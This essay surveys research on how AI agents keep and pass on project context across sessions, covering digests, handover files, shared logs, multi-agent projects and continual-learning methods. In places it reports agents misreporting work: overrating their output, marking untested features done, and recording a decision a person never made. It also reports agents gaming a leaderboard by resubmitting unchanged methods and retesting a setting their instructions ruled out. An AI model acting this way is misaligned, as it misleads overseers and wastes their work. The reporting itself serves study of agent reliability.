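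*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen et al., 2026) compared ways of storing history in Kaggle machine-learning competitions and in writing fast GPU code, which are closer to AI research. The agents made 50 or 100 attempts at each task with only 32,000 tokens of context, and the baseline dropped the oldest attempts. Keeping a short digest of every attempt, which the agent could expand when needed, raised scores by 8.6% on average and helped in all six combinations of model and benchmark. A single running summary raised scores by only 0.3%. This fits the earlier model of handovers, in which a summary loses a little more information each time the harness rewrites it.

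Their agent MLEvolver combines the digests with a library of lessons and deletes any lesson that goes unused for five attempts in a row. Using GPT-6 Sol, it won medals in 16 of 22 competitions. In the separate tests, digests improved competition results by 7.9% for the weakest model and 1.6% for GPT-6 Sol, which was already close to the gold-medal standard without them. GPT-6 Sol still gained 8.3% on GPU code, where there was more room to improve, so a stronger model doesn't necessarily need less history.

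### Keeping hypotheses and lessons

Other systems also record why they ran an experiment. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes the AI Scientist, which carries out a machine-learning project from the first idea to a finished paper. It builds an archive of ideas, each with a hypothesis and an experimental plan, and discards those too similar to published work. One version keeps an experimental journal and uses it to guide its next steps. A more open-ended version arranges its experiments in a tree, where each node holds the plan, code, errors, results and a critique of the code. This version also tracks which settings it has already tried.

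The AI Scientist wrote a paper that scored above the average acceptance threshold at a conference workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. It was one of three papers that people had selected from a larger number to submit, and the other two scored below the threshold. The system used models from 2025 or earlier. Each project usually took between several hours and a little over 15 hours, so the result shows that experiment records can support a short project, but it doesn't show whether they can support one that lasts for months.

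More recent systems try to make each entry useful to a reader who didn't see the experiment. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), the agent must record its motivation and the exact change before each experiment, and it reads the whole log at the start of every session. *DAGLoop* (2026) also stores the expected effect and the test conditions. *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026) has a separate agent write up each failure, because the agent that failed may describe it as a near miss. Any of these rules would have left a record of the seven orderings the researcher deleted.

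Such lessons can save a later run a lot of work. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), one agent reduced a small language model's prediction error to 0.969, from a default of about 0.998. A new agent that received the first agent's file of lessons started at 0.977, with nearly three quarters of the improvement already made. Both agents worked on the same problem, so the result does not show whether lessons transfer between research tasks.

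Written reasons don't always help, however. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) measured how often agents repeated bad choices and found a rate of 70% with no memory, 70% with summaries of past trials, and 80% with written reasons. The 30 trials were too few to tell whether reasons made things worse, but the expected benefit did not appear.

### When the record is enough

According to Romera-Paredes and colleagues, FunSearch works best when a program can score candidates quickly, when the scores show partial progress, and when people can isolate the part that needs improving. Under these conditions, a new model can rerun any stored program and see its score, so it doesn't have to trust an earlier agent's judgment. If a good idea drops out of the database, trying again takes little time.

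The fourth premise of the argument for continual learning looks wrong for problems of this kind, because a very large number of attempts can make up for the lack of a persistent researcher. Some AI research is of this kind, such as making training code run faster, which AlphaEvolve did for the language model it was using.

But someone still has to turn the problem into a score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve and found that they spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which scoring would lead to valid solutions. Much of their project context ended up in the evaluator, where AlphaEvolve could use it without information about how the experts had arrived at it.

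### Slow experiments and repeated failures

Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, ran two versions of Karpathy's loop for Amazon's book recommendations. One version looked for books a customer might buy next, and each of its 60 or more experiments took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs. The other sorted books into clusters, and its 150 or more experiments took 6 to 52 minutes each. A million 14-hour experiments, run one after another, would take about 1,600 years, so the first version could not rely on running as many trials as FunSearch.

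The agents also repeated known failures. The instructions for the clustering system stated that training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) caused overfitting and that the agent should not test it again. The agent tested it at least six more times, reasoning that the circumstances were now different. Changed circumstances can be a good reason to retest. For example, the researcher's old limit on batch size no longer applied once the lab had new machines. A record of a failure is therefore more useful if it includes the conditions under which the failure occurred, but the agent still has to judge whether they have changed enough to justify another 15-hour run.

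When the book-buying system stopped improving, a second agent reviewed the history and suggested a new direction. Three experiments later, the share of customers' next purchases that the system found had risen from 5.48% to 5.98%. For the clustering system, people provided the new directions. There was no controlled comparison, but the case suggests that noticing a dead end doesn't always require a person who has followed the project from the start. The agent running most of these long experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and current models may need less help.

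### Noisy scores

A database that ranks programs by score will also favor lucky ones. Suppose an agent runs the same program 83 times and records an improvement whenever a score beats all the previous ones. The kth run has a 1 in k chance of doing so, and the expected number of false improvements is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/83 ≈ 4

Autoresearch kept 15 changes from its 83 experiments, so most were probably real improvements, but a single score for each can't show which ones were. The AI Scientist checks its results by repeating experiments with different random seeds. Five repeats take less than half an hour in autoresearch and about three days when each run takes 15 hours. At Amazon, the best book-buying result was 6.90%, compared with 3.79% for a model that engineers had tuned by hand. When Chandran and colleagues tested the model with the best result on 11 dates, it averaged 6.18%, still a large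 improvement.

### When the measure is in doubt

The clustering system had to group similar books. Its agent found it could raise the score by creating more clusters, until many of the smallest held only one book. People then limited the number of levels and added other measures. The agent was not allowed to change the evaluator, which is a sensible rule because it prevents cheating, but it also never questioned the measure. None of the 15 runs met all three of the researchers' criteria. The record of these failures was still valuable, because the researchers concluded from it that the criteria conflicted and that they needed a solution outside the model.

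The change to the test questions in March would cause a similar problem for a program database. If the old questions were easier, programs from February would have inflated scores, and the system would keep selecting them as parents. Once someone noticed, rescoring every program would fix this, and for a problem like FunSearch's it would take little compute.

Agents can sometimes notice problems that their score doesn't measure. The hand-tuned book-buying model covered only about 17% of the catalog, because the other books had no record of being bought together with another book. While working on something else, the agent noticed this gap and designed a way to cover the missing books using their descriptions, although nobody had asked it to and coverage was not part of its score. It could notice the gap because its instructions happened to include statistics about the data.

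## Many short-lived agents sharing documents

A project suffers when an experienced researcher leaves, because she takes unwritten knowledge with her. Agents could avoid this by writing down everything important. Each agent would read the project's records, do one piece of work, update the records for the next agent and stop. If the records were good enough, no agent would need to stay on a project for more than a few hours. The second premise of the argument for continual learning, that documents can't supply most project context, would then be false for agents.

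Program databases already work this way when a program can score each attempt. Under this proposal, agents would also hand over plans, reasons and unfinished work. In the running example, the first agent would list the orderings of the training text worth testing and mark them as untested. Each later agent would test one and record the score, the settings and the version of the test questions. The seven failed orderings and the change in March would then still be on record.

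### The handover in Anthropic's harness

Anthropic built a harness of this kind in 2025 for software projects too long for one context window. ericfode's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* summarizes the problems the harness was meant to solve. Agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context with the code half finished. Later agents saw that much of the program existed and declared the project complete. Agents also marked features as done without testing them from start to finish.

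In the harness, the first session only prepares the project. According to AI Engineer, it turns a short request, such as one for a clone of Slack, into a list of features, a progress file, a Git repository that stores the code's history, and a start-up script. Maxim AI's *The Discipline Layer* reports that the list for a clone of Anthropic's chat website had more than 200 features. The first session marked all of them as failing, so a later agent could not easily mistake a partly built program for a finished one.

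Each later session then follows the same routine:

1. It reads the progress file and the Git history to find out where the work stands.
2. It works on one feature.
3. It tests the feature by operating the program in a web browser.
4. It leaves the code in working order and records what it did.

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* credits the progress file and the Git history with letting a new agent quickly understand the state of the work. The tests also matter because the next agent can run them to check what works, without having to trust the progress file.

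Anthropic later dropped the resets from a new version of the harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had tended to finish early when its context window seemed nearly full. Compaction didn't stop this, but starting a fresh agent with a written handover did. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have this problem, so it could work in one continuous session with compaction. The frequent handovers were therefore partly a workaround for one model's weakness. But the later runs lasted only hours, and a project of several months would still need some way to pass on what agents had learned.

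In the same work, Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own output even when it is mediocre. This is a danger for any written handover, because an agent that overrates its output will also write an overoptimistic progress file. Anthropic added a separate agent to test the program and report faults. At first this agent found real problems but then talked itself into approving the work anyway. Its grading became reasonable only after several rounds of changes to its instructions.

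### A C compiler from 2,000 sessions

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a much larger project from early 2026. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, asked 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. No agent was in charge, and the agents communicated only through files in the shared repository. An agent claimed a task by creating a small text file named after it. When the agent finished, it merged its changes with the other agents' and deleted the file, and a new session began with an empty context window.

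Over two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions produced a 100,000-line compiler for just under $20,000. An average session therefore cost about $10 and added about 50 lines to the final program. The compiler can build Linux for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. However, the programs it compiles run slowly, and it relies on GCC, an established compiler, for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs.

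Carlini set the goal, specified some of the design, and put most of his effort into the tests and the feedback the agents received. He also stepped in when they got stuck. Compiling Linux was one large task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini wrote a new test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC and only a random selection of files with the new compiler. Each agent could then look for bugs in different files.

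The project is evidence against Naur's claim that nobody can revive a program from documents alone. No agent kept its understanding of the compiler for longer than a session, yet the program kept improving for most of the two weeks. But as Naur feared, agents often rewrote functions that already existed, and towards the end new features and fixes frequently broke old ones. It helped that C compilers are well understood, with public test suites and an existing compiler to compare against. Willison (2026) quotes a review in which Chris Lattner, who created the compiler project LLVM, argues that design and stewardship become more important as AI automates the writing of code.

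### AutoScientists

Research gives agents less guidance, because nobody knows in advance which experiments will work. In *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), nine agents shared a log of every experiment, the best program so far, a forum for proposals, and lists of dead ends. Three agents studied the log and proposed experiments, and six ran them. The agents divided themselves into teams, criticized proposals before using computing time on them, and reorganized when a team stopped making progress. Each agent also kept its own memory files, so they were not purely short-lived. Existing benchmarks supplied the goals and the scores.

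In one task, Karpathy's, agents improve a small language model in five-minute training runs. The team of nine agents needed 34 experiments to reach an error that a single agent reached in 65. In a second test, both systems started from a program that the team had already improved, and both could read the same list of dead ends. The team accepted seven further improvements in 93 experiments, although one was only a recalibration of the starting score. The single agent found none in 100 experiments. Both systems had the same computing power for experiments, but the team used more tokens, so some of its advantage may have come from extra thinking.

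Gao and colleagues also removed parts of the system. In the table, higher scores are better for the first three tasks, which are biomedical, and lower scores are better for the language model.

| Task | Full system | Shared log, no comments on others' work | Shared log, fixed teams | Isolated agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that block a heart channel | 0.867 | 0.819 | 0.807 | 0.853 |
| Communication between cells | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.628 | 0.435 |
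| Drugs binding to blood proteins | 0.873 | 0.714 | 0.811 | 0.784 |
| Training a language model | 0.9777 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 | 0.9833 |

The full system always did best, but a shared log alone was not enough. On the language model, agents with a log and fixed teams did no better than isolated agents, and on the first task they did worse. The benefit seems to have depended on agents criticizing one another's plans and changing direction in response to the log.

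### Automated alignment researchers

The closest match to the proposal comes from Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open-weight models. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Every attempt began in a fresh session, with a memory file listing that agent's earlier attempts and their scores. The agents also shared a literature survey, a leaderboard, and a forum with the code for each method.

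Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper giving its reasons and the exact method. The harness froze the paper before any results came in, so the agent could not invent a better explanation afterwards. Later agents and people therefore had a more reliable record of why an agent had tried each method than most human projects provide.

The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of two and a half years in AI safety and up to eight hours for each idea. On all seven faults that people proposed ideas for, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost around $960, excluding GPUs.

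Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 methods, so it benefited from luck. Still, starting agents from a researcher's idea did not improve their results, which suggests they didn't need an experienced person to choose the direction. However, people had already chosen the faults and built the tests, and each attempt took only about half an hour of training.

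The forum may have helped. The agents closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score on sycophancy with it and 17.1% without it. But each figure comes from one run, and the full system closed 29.4% in another comparison, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### When a machine can check the record

An agent has the least need to trust its predecessors when a computer can check their work. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The problem was famous and precisely stated, so nobody had to invent the goal or decide what would count as success.

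Suppose a series of agents wrote a million-line proof in Lean. At an assumed ten tokens a line, it would fill a million-token context window ten times. An agent extending the proof would not have to read it all, because it could use an earlier result from its statement alone, and Lean would reject that result if its proof were wrong. People would still have to check that the Lean statement was the one they meant to prove.

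Most research records have no such checker. A later agent can rerun an experiment, but no program can confirm that the experiment measured the right thing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated alignment research could look convincing while containing critical errors that neither people nor agents notice.

### Overwritten, duplicated and false records

Agents can damage a shared record by editing it at the same time. If two agents open the same table and each adds a row, whichever saves last can erase the other's row. This is partly why the contract notes described earlier were missing facts until each contract got its own page. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes another safeguard. An agent sends its edit with a fingerprint of the version it read, and the system can refuse the edit if the file has changed since.

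These methods protect files, but they don't stop agents from duplicating work. The 16 agents working on the compiler could claim separate tasks at first, but they got in one another's way once only one large task remained.

False entries are harder to deal with because every later agent may read them. In *The decision was mine, except I never made it*, Ward (2026) describes an agent following a decision that he had never made and that was the opposite of what he wanted. An earlier agent had apparently recorded it as his in a shared document. Ward says this has happened several times, and he thinks such errors are especially persistent because models learn to defer to people's decisions. In the running example, a note that the researcher had ruled out an idea could end work on it, even if she had only wondered aloud whether it would fail.

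Copies of the false entry can also spread into other documents before anyone notices. ZenML's *Context Engineering and Memory Management for Production Agent Systems* reports that Anthropic stores every version of a memory so that people can undo a bad change, but this helps only after somebody has found the error. Linking each decision to the message in which a person made it would let agents check the entry themselves.

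A shared leaderboard can spread lucky results too. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score. One such rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, where other agents could have mistaken it for an improvement and built on it.

### What copies gain and lose

A team of copies can gather experience in parallel, and each copy can use a discovery as soon as another has recorded it. The copies have identical skills, so a laboratory can replace any of them immediately, and none will leave for another job. In terms of the earlier model of handovers, facts kept in a permanent file don't fade gradually across sessions, but any fact left unrecorded is lost at the first handover.

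Agents with the same skills also share the same habits. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own improved answers, and 95% of those for reducing power seeking used one family of techniques. If five agents each had a 95% chance of choosing the same approach, all five would choose it 77% of the time. Chen and colleagues tried accepting only methods that another model rated as novel. In a wider test of behavior, the resulting method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

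More seriously, nobody may understand the project as a whole. Even after the compiler could handle each file of the Linux kernel separately, some pairs of files failed together, and an agent working on one file would have had little chance of seeing why. Carlini was the one who noticed that all 16 agents were stuck on the same bug and found a way to divide the work. In *AutoScientists*, the three agents that studied the log did part of this job. Removing them lowered the score on the heart-channel task from 0.867 to 0.738, a larger drop than when the agents worked in isolation.

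A laboratory could therefore assign one agent to maintain the overview and replace that agent whenever its context window filled up. Each replacement would have to rebuild the overview from documents, and over six months the full record would become far too long to read at once. These projects lasted two weeks at most, and people had largely settled the goals and tests in advance. They are evidence against the fourth premise for work of that kind, since large numbers of agents did make up for short memories. But none of them required an agent to realize, as someone on the researcher's project must, that a change to the test had made months of earlier scores misleading.

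## Training experience into the model's weights

Notes, logs and program databases don't change the model's weights, but a laboratory can also train the model on accumulated experience. The main technical risk is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases what the model learned earlier.

### How new training erases old learning

A model with two weights can show the problem. It multiplies each of two input numbers by a weight and adds the results. In task A, the right answer for the input (1, 1) is 2, and suppose training leaves both weights at 1. In task B, the right answer for the input (1, 0) is 3. The second weight has no effect on the output for this input, so training on B changes only the first weight, which rises to 3. The model now gets task B right, but its answer to task A is 4 instead of 2.

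The model had room for both tasks, because weights of 3 and −1 give both right answers. Training on B alone doesn't find them, since nothing in B shows that the second weight should change. The main remedies either supply that information or limit what training can change:

- **Replaying old data.** If training alternates between the two examples, the weights settle at 3 and −1. Somebody has to keep the old data, and training takes longer as it piles up.
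- **Penalizing change.** Training adds a cost for moving a weight away from its old value. If this cost counts as much as errors on task B, the first weight stops at 2 and both answers are off by 1. A well-known version from 2016, elastic weight consolidation, sets a higher cost for weights that matter more to the old tasks.
- **Adding a small module.** The original weights stay fixed, and a module adds 2 to the first weight during task B. Task A is safe, but something has to decide when to switch the module on.
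- **Updating few parameters.** Suppose each input has a third number, which is 0 in task A and 1 in task B, and its weight starts at 0. Raising only that weight to 2 solves task B and leaves task A alone.

The most common small module is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A layer's weights form a table W, and LoRA learns a correction to it that is the product of two thin tables, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With 16 columns in B and 16 rows in A, the correction needs only about 131,000. A provider can therefore run one copy of a large model and keep a separate correction for each customer or project. But a correction that is always on also changes the model's answers to old questions. Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) warn in *Skill Neologisms* that such methods still risk catastrophic forgetting, and they regard adding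 new skills scalably as an open problem.

### Sparse memory, Nested Learning and sleep

Sparse memory fine-tuning, which Jessy Lin and colleagues introduced in 2025, updates only a few parameters of a language model. The model has a large table of memory slots, and each token uses only a handful of them. The method finds the slots that a new text uses much more than ordinary training text does, and trains only those. Lin and colleagues taught new facts to a model with 1.3 billion parameters and tested it on general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% after they fine-tuned all the weights, 71% after LoRA, and 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning, which taught it the new facts equally well.

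Nested Learning, also from 2025, varies how often different weights change. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, explain that an ordinary model has only two extremes. Attention adapts to every token but keeps nothing once the context ends, while the layers that hold the knowledge from pretraining never change. An architecture called Hope adds layers between the two. Each layer ℓ saves up corrections and applies them every C_ℓ steps:

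θ_ℓ → θ_ℓ − η Σ g_t

Here θ_ℓ is the layer's weights, g_t is the correction from step t, η sets the size of the change, and the sum covers the last C_ℓ steps. If C_ℓ is 1,000 tokens for one layer and 100,000 for another, the first can adapt within a page or two, while the second changes slowly and keeps older knowledge longer. This delays forgetting but doesn't prevent it, because new knowledge still has to fit into the same number of weights.

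Google Research's October 2026 announcement, *The sleep framework*, presents a further step in which the model processes its recent experience between periods of use. This step, called sleep, has two stages. In consolidation, the system switches on new weights in a slower layer and trains the enlarged model to reproduce what the smaller one had learned in its faster layers. In dreaming, the model writes and trains on its own practice material about the new knowledge, and reinforcement learning rewards material that improves the model's results.

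To test for forgetting, Behrouz and colleagues had models learn to translate first one language and then another, both missing from their training. A model that relied on in-context learning lost most of its gains. Hope with three rounds of consolidation did almost as well as when it learned each language separately. A model trained with ordinary fine-tuning forgot at least one of the languages.

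They also tested whether a model could answer questions about short passages after training on them, with the passages no longer in view:

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the passages | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL, an earlier method in which the model writes its own training material | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

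Fine-tuning directly on the passages taught the model almost nothing it could use. A laboratory that trained a model directly on its run logs might get equally poor results, and would probably have to turn the logs into questions, explanations and exercises first. Even with sleep, the model got more than half of the questions wrong, although it had trained on the passages that contained the answers.

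It is also unclear how well these methods would work in the largest models. Behrouz and colleagues found that sleep also improved scores on reasoning tests, but those tests used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

### Notes and trained weights on the same puzzles

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) compared written memory with weight training on the same set of puzzles. Each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one grid into another, and the agent has to work out the rule from examples. The agent received 200 grids from 25 puzzles, seeing each puzzle eight times, often after a long gap and always with a new grid. The penalty was one point for each example requested or wrong answer, and 16 points for each unsolved grid. Lenton and colleagues then froze the agent and tested it on 100 new grids from the familiar puzzles and on 100 puzzles it had never seen.

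The student was Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model running in an agent harness. In the weight-training version, a stronger teacher model, GLM-5.3 Flash, wrote what it would have done in situations the student had been in, and training adjusted a LoRA module to imitate these replies. The table shows how many of its points each version saved, compared with the same system starting fresh on every grid.

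| What the student kept | Familiar puzzles | New puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| The teacher's notes, with instructions for using them | 34% | −5% |
| All the teacher's files, loaded into every prompt | 64% | 2% |
| Trained weights | 57% | 29% |

On familiar puzzles, the teacher's files worked about as well as training once the student had all of them in its context. Only training helped on new puzzles, where the trained student solved 49.0%, compared with 19.2% for the untrained one.

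Part of that 30-point gain came from learning to use the harness. The untrained student solved about 31% of the new puzzles in a plain loop with no tools, roughly 12 points more than it solved with the harness. Making up that difference accounts for about 12 points of the gain, which leaves about 18 for better puzzle solving. As another check, Lenton and colleagues gave the untrained student the rules of play that its teacher had read. This saved 9% of its points on new puzzles, about a third of what training saved.

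The low scores for notes also partly reflect what agents chose to write down. When the teacher model played the puzzles itself, its notes saved 12% on familiar ones. Instructions to write, test and store a program for each puzzle raised the saving to 74%. The instructions produced no measurable gain on new puzzles, but the teacher had little room to improve because it solved more than 90% of them without any memory.

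One of the experiments resembles Patel's saxophone lesson. After the 200 grids, the teacher wrote the student a letter with its best advice for future puzzles. The student had the letter in its context throughout the tests but did no better on new puzzles. By imitating the teacher's replies to thousands of particular situations, the student learned something it did not learn from the letter. A larger model might have made better use of the advice.

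The training was expensive for what it taught. The teacher produced 21,047 replies for those 200 grids, totaling 21.3 million tokens. The replies cost $71 and the training, which used 263 GPU-hours, cost $1,182. Together that was about $6 per grid. The method also relied on a teacher that was already far better at the task. When Lenton and colleagues instead trained the student on the outcomes of its own games, it stalled after a few early wins. A laboratory training the strongest available model would have no stronger model to use as a teacher, though people could provide some of the corrections.

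### Facts and skills

Training on one kind of work can improve a model at another. Surge AI, a company that sells training data, trained a 122-billion-parameter model on long office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and web research. The model also improved on software engineering tests, although none of the training tasks involved coding. It can't have learned facts about the code in those tests, so it must have learned something more general, perhaps how to plan or check its work.

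The reason for the batch size of 256, by contrast, applies to only one script. One sentence in a file can state it fully, whereas training might need many rewritten versions of that sentence, and the model could still output 512 instead of 256.

The researcher's hunch about the probable dead end may be partly a skill. A laboratory with records of thousands of experiments could train a model to predict which ideas will fail, and those predictions might serve the same purpose as the hunch. But the model would learn mainly from other projects, because eleven failed orderings are very few examples, and the hunch might depend on this project's peculiarities.

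### Retraining as a way for an organization to learn

A company could update its model every few months instead of after every session. It would collect its code, run logs, reviews and discussions, train the next version of the model on them, release that version to its staff and agents, and start collecting again. Each agent would still have fixed weights, but the organization as a whole would learn through successive releases.

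Companies have done parts of this for years. In 2022 Google reported on a half-billion-parameter code-completion model that it had trained on its internal code. More than 10,000 of its engineers used the tool, and they spent 6% less time coding between builds and tests than a control group without it. In 2023 Google reported that engineers were resolving 7.5% of code reviewers' comments by applying edits from a model trained on the company's development records. These results are old, and the 6% measures the value of having the tool at all, so a model trained only on public code might have achieved much of that reduction.

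Live usage can provide training data much faster. Cursor trains its completion model on which suggestions users accept. As of September 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next one took two hours or less. Cursor reported that month that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Dantuluri's *continualcode* describes a small coding agent that trains on its user's corrections. With models of 4 and 30 billion parameters, the agent's coding scores rose early and then leveled off.

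Research is harder to learn from in this way. Cursor finds out almost immediately whether a user wanted a suggestion, while a laboratory may need weeks to find out whether an experiment was worth running. A laboratory also runs far fewer experiments than Cursor makes suggestions.

Some results from *Continual-ARC* favor occasional retraining over frequent small updates. Lenton and colleagues also trained one student on the games of two or four users, each with 25 puzzles of their own. The saving on new puzzles rose from 29% with one user to 40% with two, but was 39% with four. When they trained the original model once on all four users' data, in random order, the saving was 46%. With one or two users, training once worked about as well as frequent updates. In the one-user run, 152 of the 177 training rounds changed nothing because the new training brought no improvement.

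Retraining less often also makes replay cheaper. Lenton and colleagues replayed every earlier game in each round and found no measurable forgetting. If a laboratory did this after each of 125 working days, it would process

1 + 2 + … + 125 = 7,875

days' worth of records, or 63 times the full record. If it retrained every 25 days, the total would be 375 days' worth, only three times the full record. In practice it could replay a sample of the old data, and it would also have to mix in enough general material to protect the model's other abilities. Behrouz and colleagues consider full retraining on an expanded dataset effective, but too expensive to do often.

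### The delay before a model knows

Retraining less often also delays new information from reaching the model. Suppose a laboratory retrains every P days and needs L days to train, test and release each version after it stops collecting data. Information about an event reaches the released model L to L + P days later, or L + P/2 days on average. If P is 90 and L is 60, the delay is between 60 and 150 days and averages 105.

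In the running example, the test questions changed in March. If the laboratory stopped collecting data at the end of that month, the first model whose training data could include the change would be ready at the end of May, so an agent working in April would need a note about it. In a 180-day project, nothing that happened after day 120 could be trained into the weights before the project ended. Periodic retraining is therefore a poor way to carry context within a project, but it could pass lessons from one project to the next.

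A laboratory could shorten the delay by training a LoRA module for each project every night. But a single night's records might contain very little worth learning, and whoever approved the update would have only hours to test it.

### Access, deletion and bad data

Once a company has trained a model on a confidential project's records, anyone who can use the model might get it to reveal them, including people who can't open the project's shared folder. Training a separate module for each project would reduce this risk, but each project would then miss the lessons in the others' modules. Lenton and colleagues raise the same problem for systems that learn from several users at once, but their benchmark doesn't measure such leaks.

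Deleting a note takes a moment, but the surest way to remove a record from a model's weights is to restore a version from before the model learned it and repeat the later training without it. Lenton and colleagues kept every version of their LoRA module, so they could restore the student from any round. Restoring an old version also discards everything good the model has learned since, and the company has to know when the model learned the bad record.

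Training can also make temporary mistakes permanent. In one of Lenton and colleagues' experiments, the student model often misread the teacher's move, which appeared in a tool's output, as a move already made. Training reinforced this mistake, and the student played worse than before. In the researcher's project, training on the February scores could teach a model that certain orderings work well, and no one could fix this by correcting a line of text.

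*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* cites evidence that successfully correcting a fact in the weights can still damage unrelated abilities. It also lists as an open question which source an agent should trust when its weights and notes disagree.

### When training beats looking things up

The alternative is to leave the weights alone and search the same records whenever the agent has a question. Searching is better for facts that change, that only a few people are allowed to see, or that must be exactly right. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes weights as attractive for knowledge and skills that are stable, well tested and frequently used. For example, an agent that writes code in a company's private programming language all day would otherwise have to load the manual into every session.

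Training also has an advantage when the useful lesson is spread over more material than an agent can read. The teacher's replies in *Continual-ARC* would have filled the student's context window 162 times. Search could have retrieved a few replies, but probably not the general way of playing they had in common.

The two approaches can be combined. In a 2024 case study on agriculture, Balaguer and colleagues at Microsoft found that fine-tuning raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points and that adding search raised it by another 5. Engram, an AI memory company, gave models a fixed set of good notes and used reinforcement learning to teach them which notes to read and when to check the original documents (*Learning in a world of notes*, 2026). In Engram's own tests, accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points, and the trained models beat leading models that had the same notes. The company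 also reports that the gains lasted when the notes changed.

For research projects, this is probably the most promising near-term use of weight training. The facts stay in files, and the model learns a skill useful in every project. The agent in the running example might learn to check whether a test had changed before comparing two scores, though it would still depend on somebody having recorded the change.

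### Sutton and Javed's case for constant updating

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks that a system that stops learning when its makers release it is missing a central part of intelligence. He and his former student Khurram Javed have started a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue from what they call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent or simulator. An agent's knowledge is therefore an approximation, which the agent has to keep updating as its situation changes.

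This supports the second premise of the argument about AI researchers, that nobody can supply most project context in advance. But the weights don't necessarily have to change, because a note that the test questions changed in March also updates the agent's picture of the world. The case for changing the weights is stronger if agents need new skills during a project, as the student in *Continual-ARC* did when it faced new puzzles.

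Sutton and Javed also call synthetic data "a big mistake". The sleep results seem to contradict this, because most of the improvement disappeared when the model could no longer write its own practice material. But that material was based on real passages, and the test measured recall of facts. Their objection is stronger for an agent that has to discover something nobody has written down, because it can't generate reliable practice material about a subject it doesn't yet understand.

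Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" using the ideas behind continual backpropagation. This method keeps resetting a small share of a network's least useful units during training, so that some capacity is always free for new learning. It mainly addresses a related problem called loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes worse at learning new things after long training. To protect old knowledge, the system also has to identify which units still matter for a task it hasn't encountered in months. Oak Lab's goal is a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. By comparison, each of the eight GPUs in the machine that trained *Continual-ARC*'s 9-billion-parameter student can draw several hundred watts.

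## Evidence from inside AI companies: people who carry the context

Inside AI companies, agents work on real research projects alongside staff. If the agents lack project context, staff have to supply it, and the time this takes should limit how much the agents speed up research. Anthropic has published figures on how its staff and agents divide the work, and METR has studied how much faster the company's models are improving.

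### How Anthropic divides the work

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described staff who set the goals and increasingly leave Claude to find the method. By May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code came out in February 2025. One employee had not written any code for about five months. Claude also runs experiments, and an automated reviewer checks proposed code changes. People still choose the problems, decide which results to trust, and judge when an approach is a dead end.

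Agents sometimes need little briefing. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude some text, access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when it would normally take two or three days. In another case, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, and Anthropic notes that people struggle to hold so much unfamiliar context in their heads. In both cases, Claude could apparently find most of the facts it needed in the code and the running systems.

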